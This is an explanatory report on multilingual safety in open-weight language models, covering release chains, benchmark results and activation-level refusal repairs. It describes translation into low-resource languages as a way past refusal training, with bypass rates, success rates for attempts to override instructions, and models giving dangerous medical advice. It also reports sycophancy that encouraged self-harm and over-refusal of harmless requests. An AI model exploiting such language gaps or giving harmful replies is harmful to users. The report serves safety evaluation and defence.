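# Whether open-weight model developers should be responsible for safety in every language

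## Open-weight models and the chain from developer to user

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The best known are large language models, which respond to text with text, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Companies, hospitals, charities and governments use them because they can run them on their own computers and adapt them to their own work, including in languages the original developer paid little attention to. Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests, but that training works less well in some languages than in others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which declined 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text but 43.9% in languages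 with little. A model often passes through several organisations before it reaches the public, so it is not obvious who should answer for the harm when a safeguard that works in English fails in Swahili.

### What releasing the weights means

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the numerical parameters that set how much importance a model gives to different parts of its input. When a person sends a message, a program turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights in many layers of arithmetic, and uses the result to choose the next piece of a word. It repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The program is short and easy to obtain, but the weights are expensive because only a long training run produces them. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 7 billion parameters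 takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

A model's grammar, medical knowledge and tendency to refuse dangerous requests all arise from the same numbers in its weights file, which contains no list of rules that a person could read. Anyone who adjusts those numbers for one purpose can therefore disturb the model's other abilities and behavior.

A developer that keeps its weights private lets people use the model only through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's computers. An open-weight developer puts the file containing the weights online. People often call such releases "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most leave out the training data and the training code. (Their framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation,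 and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases its own open-weight models.) They also stress that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the company has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

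A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over each downloaded copy. The developer cannot monitor a copy because it runs on another person's machine and sends nothing back. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and an organisation that has adapted the old version would have to repeat its own training on the new one. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people find open-weight models, can take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this puts a real obstacle in the way of casual malicious users, but copies already downloaded continue to work.

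Hosted services also use separate filters to screen requests and replies. A developer can publish such a filter with the weights, but users can leave it out. Tse and colleagues conclude that the safety training in the weights is the developer's only protection that still applies after release, and that it lasts only until someone trains it away.

The developer can still count downloads, examine adapted versions that other people publish, and read incident reports. Tse and colleagues recommend using the last two of these indirect signals, but concede that they still leave a gap in what the developer can see. A version that an organisation adapts and runs privately does not show up in any of the three.

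### From pretraining to deployment

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting what comes next. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, from trillions of words and pieces of words. The developer alone decides how much of that text is in English and how much in Swahili, and it seldom publishes the proportions. Nobody further along the chain can change that decision. With weights alone, an organisation cannot rebuild a model on a different mixture of data or with a different architecture, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026); it can only add further training.

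A freshly pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. The developer therefore trains it again to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, name two common methods of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model sample requests with suitable replies and adjusts the weights until the model produces similar replies. In preference optimisation, the developer uses pairs of replies to the same request, in which people or another model have marked the better reply, and adjusts the weights to make replies like it more likely. Both methods need examples, and the developer chooses which languages they are in. At this point the developer can still test the model in any language, find weaknesses and train it again.

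Release ends that freedom. The developer uploads the weights with a licence, which sets the terms of use, and usually a model card, a document that states what the model is for, how the developer tested it and often which languages it supports. A developer can also release a model in stages, which lets it stop before it publishes the weights. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then opened access through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

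Anyone may then take the file and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts chosen for a particular purpose. One of the main attractions is adapting the model to neglected languages. Even *MAIAM*, which opposes open release of the most capable systems, lists this as a benefit of open weights. Fine-tuners know their own texts and can alter every number in the model, but they don't normally have the developer's safety examples, so they can find out whether the safeguards survived only by testing. Some remove the safeguards on purpose, and Casper and colleagues put the number of text models altered this way in the thousands. Others damage the safeguards by accident, because further training on ordinary, harmless text can weaken safety training.

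Someone who fine-tunes a model may publish the new version, which others may then fine-tune again. Open-weight models often go through many such rounds in several countries, and Casper and colleagues warn that these long supply chains make it harder to tell who is accountable for a harm.

The deployer is the organisation that makes the model available to users. It installs the weights on a server, connects them to a website or phone line, writes the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and decides who may use the service. Users' conversations pass through the deployer's system and usually nobody else's. The deployer can add a guard model (a separate model that screens requests or replies for harm), pass difficult questions to a person, or switch the service off. But it may know little about the weights beyond what is in the model card, and it may lack the staff or computers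 to retrain the model.

Developer, fine-tuner and deployer are roles, and one organisation can hold more than one. A hospital that adapts a model and runs it on its own wards is both fine-tuner and deployer. European law divides these roles somewhat differently and uses its own terms, including "provider" and "downstream modifier".

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Developers rarely disclose how much text in each language went into a given model, so many researchers use Common Crawl as a stand-in, a public archive of web pages that has been a main source of training data for many language models. Software detects the language of each page, and a language's share is the percentage of pages written in it. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier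 AI*, and Aziz and colleagues both classify a language as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. Kanepajs and colleagues classify more than 90% of the world's roughly 7,000 languages as low-resource and estimate that 1.2 billion people speak them.

The table applies those cut-offs to shares from a 2026 crawl. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists these shares beside the number of people who speak each language as a first or second language.

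| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | high |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | high |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% | high |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | medium |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37% | medium |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% | medium |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | low |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | low |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | low |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | low |

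Tamil has more than 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but only a slightly larger share. Finnish has 5.5 million speakers to Tagalog's 80 million, yet its share is 37 times as large. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low share to the Philippine web being largely in English.

The measure is rough. Detection software tends to miss pages in non-Latin scripts, so the true shares of some languages are probably higher, and Common Crawl acknowledges that its collection has always leaned towards English. The classification of languages near a boundary also varies. An appendix to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) classes Bengali as medium-resource by its Common Crawl share but lists it as low-resource in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful test prompts. Burkert and colleagues, who also consider institutional support and AI companies' investment,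 place Tamil in their middle tier and Arabic in their top one.

Swahili, for example, is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa, yet Aziz and colleagues class it as low-resource by its Common Crawl share. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) treats it as a middle case, above Hausa, because researchers have assembled more curated datasets for it. But Swahili has a smaller Wikipedia than Hausa. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lists 54.4 megabytes of text for Swahili, 108 megabytes for Hausa and 10.7 gigabytes for English, roughly 200 times the Swahili figure. Whichever measure one uses, a developer that trains on web text will have far less Swahili than English.

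### A constructed example: the Swahili clinic

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a 7-billion-parameter model for general use after doing most of its safety training and testing in English. A health charity downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on Swahili health leaflets and on nurses' replies to patients. The charity tests the new version on questions about common complaints, and the answers are good. A network of clinics then installs the charity's version on a server and offers it to patients by text message.

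A patient asks the model in Swahili how many tablets of two leftover medicines to take together. It gives a number, and the combination is dangerous. When asked the same question in English, the model gives no number and tells the patient to speak to a nurse first.

The developer has never heard of the clinics. The charity tested for accuracy but did not think to test whether the model refused questions it should refuse. The clinic network has the whole exchange in its message log, but its staff had read only a sample of earlier messages and found nothing unusual. Because the original weights are public, an investigator could ask the unmodified model the patient's question in Swahili many times. If it gives the same sort of answer, the weakness was present at release. If it reliably withholds the number, the charity's training probably removed the safeguard. In either case, a filter or a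 nurse at the clinics might have caught the reply.

Similar cases have occurred. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI. In Hausa, the model recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

The question is who should have made sure that the Swahili answers were safe, and who should answer for the harm when they were not. Responsibility could fall on the developer, even for languages it may never have meant the model to be used in. It could instead fall on the fine-tuner for the language it chose to add, or on the deployer for whatever languages its users write in. A rule could also divide the work, for instance by requiring the developer to publish test results for each language and the clinics to act on them.

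## What it means for a model to be safe in a language

A rule that makes developers publish safety results for each language has to specify what they should measure. Researchers most often compare the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in Swahili with the share it refuses in English. That comparison would have missed much of the risk at the Swahili clinic. The patient who asked about leftover medicines needed to be warned and to see a nurse. A model that refused every question about medicines would have withheld the warning, and a model that misread the question could have given a dangerous answer to an innocent request.

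Under a fuller definition, a model is safe in a language if it declines harmful requests, answers harmless ones, understands what people are asking, and recognises harms specific to the places where people speak the language.

### The parts of the definition

The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many studies report the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply, under names such as "attack success rate". The two rates do not always add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor contain anything useful to a wrongdoer. The language safety gap is the difference between a model's results in one language and in a reference language, usually English.

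The harmless refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly declines. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports tests of two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in English and 11 other languages. One of them declined unsafe requests about equally often in every language, but its harmless refusal rate was 6.4% in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. People who wrote to it in those languages were therefore two to nearly four times as likely as people who wrote in English to have a harmless request declined. A tester who used only harmful requests would have found almost no gap between languages. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both kinds of request.

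A model can seem safe in a language because it understands that language poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with human labels for both comprehension and harm. It concludes that where models understood little, most of their apparent safety came from a failure to engage with the request. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) found the same problem with copyright. Llama-3.1-8B would reproduce English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics, so Gaikwad dropped those requests from the results. This kind of safety may not last, because fine-tuning that improves a model's Yoruba also improves its ability to carry out harmful requests in Yoruba.

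Local harms are the hardest to test from a distance. The Indonesian test set that Aziz and colleagues used includes requests that native speakers wrote about regional separatism, misreadings of the state ideology Pancasila, and supernatural claims. A translated American test would probably include none of these. In the Nigerian Pidgin tests, cultural stereotyping got past the models' safeguards more often than any other kind of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, includes requests about caste superiority, which some models refused while others explained the idea or responded unsafely. For a given model, a prompt received the same safety label in every language only 12.8% of the time. That is a strict standard, since one differing label breaks the agreement, but it does show that a model's English response to a prompt is weak evidence of how safely it will respond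 to the same prompt in another language.

### A model that is useless but scores well

Suppose a tester sends three models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in Swahili. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Harmful requests declined | Harmful requests that drew a harmful reply | Harmless requests declined | Harmless requests answered usefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
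| Replies in gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary model | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 |

The model that refuses everything has a perfect harmful refusal rate but is useless to the clinic, which shows in its harmless refusal rate. The gibberish model is harder to detect. It never produces harmful content and never declines a harmless request, so it would rank above the ordinary model in a study that reported only those two figures. The last column reveals the problem, as would a separate score for whether a reply makes sense.

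Studies differ on whether gibberish counts as safe. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructed its automated judge to treat an incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answer as safe. *AfriGuard* (2026) scores safety and language quality separately, and its scoring guide does not count a reply as safe if it avoids harm only because it is incoherent. The gibberish model would score 100 out of 100 on harmful requests under the first rule and zero under the second.

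### The joint test by government institutes

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported that GPT-4's safeguards failed for under 1% of unsafe requests in English but 79% in low-resource languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) describes a later test of open-weight models by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The testers' main aim was to develop a common method, and they call the safety results indicative.

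The institutes tested Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They started from 699 prompts, which covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model break its instructions. Most were risky, but some were innocent requests that resembled risky ones. People and machines produced over 6,000 new translations, and native speakers checked them. Some languages received only part of the set. Singapore's institute ran the models. A third language model judged the replies, then human annotators judged them again, and the human verdict stood wherever the two disagreed.

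Annotators marked a reply acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm, so a reply did not have to be a refusal to be acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. For both models, the acceptable rate in every language was within about 10–15% of the rate in English.

Individual results differ more than the averages do. In tests by Japan's institute, 63.7% of attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. The two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the kind of harm. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages. Compared with the best non-English result, English was about 8% worse for one model and 14% worse for the other. Overall results in French and English were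 within about one point of each other, but French results were better on private information and worse on attempts to override instructions.

One of the models officially supported only English. The other supported several languages, including French, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean, and neither listed Cantonese. Evidently a model can keep much of its safety in languages its developer never promised to support, so a developer could reasonably test some of those languages before release. But the published results don't identify the models, so readers can't tell whether the English-only model was the weaker one.

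The annotators' notes describe problems that an acceptability rate doesn't show. When they wrote to one model in Cantonese, it replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Kenya's institute found Swahili replies that repeated the question, answered a different question, or gave part of the dangerous information before refusing. In Farsi, a model refused to reveal defence secrets but then recommended sending such information through popular messaging apps. Local law also mattered. One prompt treated a use of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, but the copyright had expired in 2016 in Canada, where the annotator was working.

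The institutes relied on a single run for each language and had few annotators, with only one for Farsi. Japan's institute also notes that the annotators could see which model had produced a reply and the automated judge's assessment of it, which may have influenced them. Testing ran up to February 2025, so the models were no longer new when the results came out.

### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), a much wider survey that appeared in October 2026, compares ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Welo Data (2026), a commercial data company, identifies Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation, so Migone's employer has a business interest in multilingual testing.

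Migone measures a model's bypass rate, which is the share of requests handled safely in English that the model handles unsafely in another language. If a model handles 80 of 100 harmful requests safely in English, and 24 of those 80 draw an unsafe reply in Hausa, its bypass rate is 24 divided by 80, or 30%. Excluding the 20 requests that failed in English keeps the model's general weaknesses from inflating its language gap. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

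Bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. Migone warns that poor translation may explain some of this, because the languages with the highest bypass rates also tended to have worse translations. But models differed in how well they handled the same languages, and those differences remained under every control in the study.

The ranking of the models was much less reliable. Migone calculated the bypass rate with three versions of the rule that limits the count to requests handled safely in English. All three versions estimate the same quantity from the same replies, yet nine of the ten models changed rank between them. Regulators and buyers should therefore be wary of claims that one model is safer than another because its bypass rate is slightly lower.

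### The Stanford study

Zhang, Patel and colleagues found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) that English was sometimes the least safe language. The Stanford University team tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most models at several randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of about 1.9 million replies. An automated judge, GPT-5.2, scored each reply.

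Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave their highest share of unsafe replies in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were more often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, with more GPT and fewer Grok configurations among them.

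A raw failure rate cannot show whether the model, the language or the particular request is responsible. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, and a safe reply is a correct answer. For one configuration, one request and one language, the equation is:

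P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ | the configuration's basic level of safety |
| δ | how much safer or less safe that configuration is in this language |
| β | how hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | how much harder the language makes requests in general |
| τ | how much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict |
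| α | how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50%, and negative numbers become less. The researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, so English is the baseline.

With θ = 1 for the configuration, β = 0 for the request, and α = 1, the bracket equals 1 in English, and the probability of a safe reply is about 73%. If in Swahili the configuration is slightly less safe (δ = −0.3), the language is slightly harder (γ = 0.2), and this request is harder still (τ = 0.5), the bracket becomes 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and the probability falls to 50%. A tester who saw only these percentages could not tell that the largest share of the fall came from this one request. Retraining the model on that request might do more good than general training in Swahili.

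The data alone can't distinguish a language that is hard overall from one in which all the requests happen to be hard, so Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also pushed the other τ values towards zero unless the data clearly supported a larger one. The full equation predicted a hidden fifth of the data better than a version without τ, which suggests that these request-specific gaps are real. The gaps were most common in the languages with the least text. In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder than in English even after accounting for the language's overall difficulty, as were 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The gaps tended to be larger for concrete subjects such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination.

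Grok's better results in Bengali could have come from a failure to understand Bengali. Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, check Grok's replies for signs of this, such as a request for a translation or an answer unrelated to the question. They then recalculated the rates without those replies or any invalid or blocked ones. Misunderstanding was most common in Javanese, where it affected 2,040 of 50,400 replies. The recalculation raised the Javanese unsafe rate from 15.39% to 16.14%, still more than 6 points below the English rate.

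The check rules out obvious confusion but not excessive caution, because it counts any refusal as a sign that the model understood. A model that half understood a Bengali request and refused it as a precaution would pass. The study also didn't include a set of harmless requests, which would have shown whether Grok refused reasonable questions more often in Bengali than in English. The study establishes that some models produce harmful content less often outside English, which covers only the first part of the definition.

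### Why the studies disagree

Migone's measure cannot show that a model is safer in another language than in English, because it leaves out requests that get an unsafe reply in English but a safe one in, for example, Hausa. Chance also raises the bypass rate. If a model gave an unsafe reply to one request in ten at random in every language, its bypass rate would be 10% even though it had no language gap. For a model that seldom gives unsafe replies in English, this effect is small and would explain little of a rate above 20%. Zhang and colleagues counted all requests in every language, so English could rank last for safety.

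The effect of language on safety also depends on the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translation raised the open model Olmo's share of harmful replies from 0% to 13.7% on one test, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores on English prompts with scores on a four-language set that includes English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. Llama 3 8B fell from 0.61 to 0.53, and since a quarter of the second set is in English, its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.50. DeepSeek's two models did slightly better on the four-language set. Studies that test different model families can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

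The choice of languages can matter even more. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92.0% in Tajik. A developer that tested only Belarusian would report a moderate problem and miss the near-total failure in Tajik. The Stanford team's ten languages include only a few with little online text, and all of those have tens of millions of speakers. Migone's 78 languages are all low-resource.

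All these comparisons depend on translation, which is generally worst where it is most needed. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that translation systems tend to do better in languages with more text. In an audit for *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a strict automated check found that 96.6% of Haitian Creole translations fully kept the original request's meaning and harmful intent, compared with 74.0% of Igbo translations. When about one in four Igbo requests has been altered, a gap of a few points between English and Igbo is very weak evidence of a difference in safety.

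A bad translation can make a model look less safe or safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that a request in their test set about stealing a car had become, in Bengali, a question about warming one up. A model that answers such a question helpfully may be marked unsafe, while a model given a translation too garbled to act on may appear safe. Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the Bengali, Chinese and Thai translations they checked, although the set's creators had presented it as the work of native translators. Bad translations produced some of the most extreme results, but they don't explain the general pattern, since translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ.

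Even a faithful translation may not be something a local person would write. When *How I Aligned Your Model* adapted requests to local culture, the share of harmful replies rose for the small model Apertus-8B in every language it shows, but fell in most languages for three other models. Because the effect varies by model and language, a developer cannot estimate it by adding a fixed margin to the translated results.

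Automated judges also make errors. In the joint test, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. They disagreed most often over replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. For one model, Japanese annotators marked 81 of 400 replies unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of those. Using the judge alone would have put the failure rate at about 10% instead of 20%. In Swahili, the judge also made the opposite error, marking some safe replies as unsafe, and it failed to recognise a refusal that began with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't".

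The Stanford team's judge did better, agreeing with two human evaluators on 93.2% and 96.6% of a sample of 300 replies, although the evaluators read most of the non-English ones through Google Translate. The choice of judge still changed some results, such as the unsafe rate for GPT-4o mini, which rose from 6.60% to 9.74% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2. A shift of that size could hide or create a small gap between languages, but not the differences that *Is Refusal Direction Universal* reports between English and Tajik.

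### What the tests show about small open-weight models

A charity with a single server will probably use a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the large studies provide little evidence about models of that size. The two models in the joint test were bigger. Zhang and colleagues left out small open models for lack of money, so the finding that English can be the least safe language should not reassure anyone who downloads one. Migone's results show that the problem extends across many languages, but a clinic cannot use a mean bypass rate to predict how the model on its server will behave in Swahili.

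In a small study, Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in English and in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave unsafe replies to none of the English requests and to 35 of the 375 others (9.3%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the individual figures are weak because the requests were machine-translated, a small guard model labelled the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results. Gaikwad ran the test on one laptop in about two hours, so a small fine-tuner or deployer could run at least a rough check of this kind.

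Aziz and colleagues found a far larger problem. Their three small models declined only half as many harmful requests in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The studies' results probably differ partly because they counted different things. A confused Yoruba reply that neither refuses nor helps lowers a refusal rate, but a guard model may well label it safe. The three models also differed from one another, declining 22.9%, 86.2% and 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili. A charity choosing one to fine-tune would want to know this first, and could not learn it from an English safety score.

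## Why safety training carries over poorly, and what repair costs

A model may refuse harmful requests less reliably in Swahili than in English because its developer used little Swahili text in pretraining, because safety training included few or no Swahili examples, or because a fine-tuner later weakened its refusals. Only the developer can change the pretraining text, and it also chooses the first safety examples. Fine-tuners and deployers can still repair some of the damage, in one case with a few dozen examples in the target language.

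### Little text and mostly English examples

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A model pretrained on enough German produces similar activations for a German sentence and its English translation, so training it to refuse a harmful request in English tends to make it refuse the German version too. If the pretraining text includes little of a language, the model's activations for that language may differ too much from the English ones for the refusal to carry over.

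*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) looked for the units in a model that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests. High-resource languages shared many of these units with one another, while low-resource languages shared fewer, both with high-resource languages and among themselves.

The developer also decides how to split text into pieces before the model processes it, and a fine-tuner normally inherits that choice. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amharic breaks into more pieces than English and that Qwen2.5 often produced corrupted Amharic script.

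Lemofouet and colleagues point out that most safety training methods were designed for English and rely on large labelled datasets that most languages lack. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) measured how far English safety examples carry over to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 English examples, then tested them on harmful requests in English, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

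In English, the share of unsafe replies fell from 10.2% to 0.6% for Llama and from 21.9% to 1.9% for Qwen3. Across the other four languages, Llama's average fell from 46.0% to 24.2%, but Qwen3's barely changed, from 41.4% to 41.3%. In Swahili, Qwen3's rate rose from 72.9% to 75.8%. A developer that tested only in English would have concluded that the training had worked equally well on both models.

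### A harm signal too weak to trigger a refusal

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply alone doesn't show which. To find out, Aziz and colleagues at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) examined the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in a June 2026 study. The study covered 23 languages: ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

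Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language, nearly all translated from English by Google Translate. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The table gives each model's refusal rate for harmful requests, with Swahili shown separately.

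| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 38.6% |

Gemma declined more harmful requests in Swahili than Qwen did in high-resource languages. All three developers faced the same shortage of Swahili on the web, so it alone cannot explain Qwen's result. Gemma is somewhat larger, and its developer, Google, may have used more Swahili text or more multilingual safety examples. Outsiders cannot tell which of these made the difference without seeing the training mixtures.

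The models also declined about 10% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, compared with about 1% in high-resource ones. In Yoruba, the worst case, Qwen declined 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful.

To look for a harm signal inside the models, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, v, that points from harmless towards harmful. Each new request x then gets a harmfulness score:

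s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the model's activations in one of its middle layers at the end of the request, and the dot product measures how far they lie along v.

In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. That was true even in some languages where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range where the models usually refused.

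As a made-up example, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6. In English, harmful requests score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. In Khmer, harmful requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1. A researcher could separate the harmful Khmer requests from the harmless ones by drawing a line at 3, but the model would answer nearly all of them. When Aziz and colleagues raised models' scores, the models refused more harmful requests, and languages with less text needed a larger increase.

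This is good evidence that the models had some information about harm that did not lead to refusals. The direction may also reflect other differences between the two sets of requests, since the harmful ones came from safety test sets and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. Aziz and colleagues partly addressed this by testing harmful requests from two other collections. The scores still separated these from harmless requests well for Qwen and Gemma, but less well for Llama.

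### A repair with 32 examples of each kind

A repair doesn't have to teach the model what is harmful if that information is already in the model. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations from high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. As the model runs, the classifier labels each request and adjusts the activations, but not the weights, to make refusal more likely for harmful requests and less likely for harmless ones.

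Across the six low-resource languages, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. In Swahili, refusals of harmful requests rose from 22.9% to 56.6% for Qwen, from 86.2% to 96.7% for Gemma and from 38.6% to 53.7% for Llama. Scores on a general-knowledge test stayed about the same, and replies took at most about 2% longer.

The examples in the target language were essential for Llama. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank from 26.6 to 19.0 percentage points with a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, but grew to 41.5 with the 64 added requests in the target language. Calibrating on one low-resource language often helped in another for Gemma, but much less for Llama, so a developer could not rely on calibrating on a few languages to cover the rest.

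Even after the repair, the models failed to decline about a third of harmful requests in low-resource languages. Most of Gemma's remaining failures occurred because the classifier labelled a harmful request harmless. Most of Qwen's occurred despite a correct label. In Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful requests, yet Qwen declined only 32.2%. More examples might improve a classifier but would not make Qwen decline the requests it already labels harmful.

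The true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than the reported ones. Human annotators checked 600 replies and agreed with the automated judge on 92.5% of them, but the judge wrongly counted 32 replies as refusals and missed 13 real ones. Aziz and colleagues caution that their method does not replace multilingual safety training.

The repair runs alongside the model, so a deployer with the right technical staff could add it without retraining. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would need to check the repair again, because further training can change the activations it depends on.

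### The refusal signal in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion in August 2026. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili using machine-translated harmful questions. Native speakers corrected the translations and also rewrote each question as people in their community might ask it.

The researchers first calculated an English refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for safe English questions from those for harmful ones. They did the same in each African language and measured how much of the English direction reappeared:

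retained share = (r_English · r_target) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

The retained share would be 100% if harmful questions moved the activations in Hausa exactly as they do in English. A share of zero means the questions don't move the activations along the English direction, and a negative share means they move them the opposite way.

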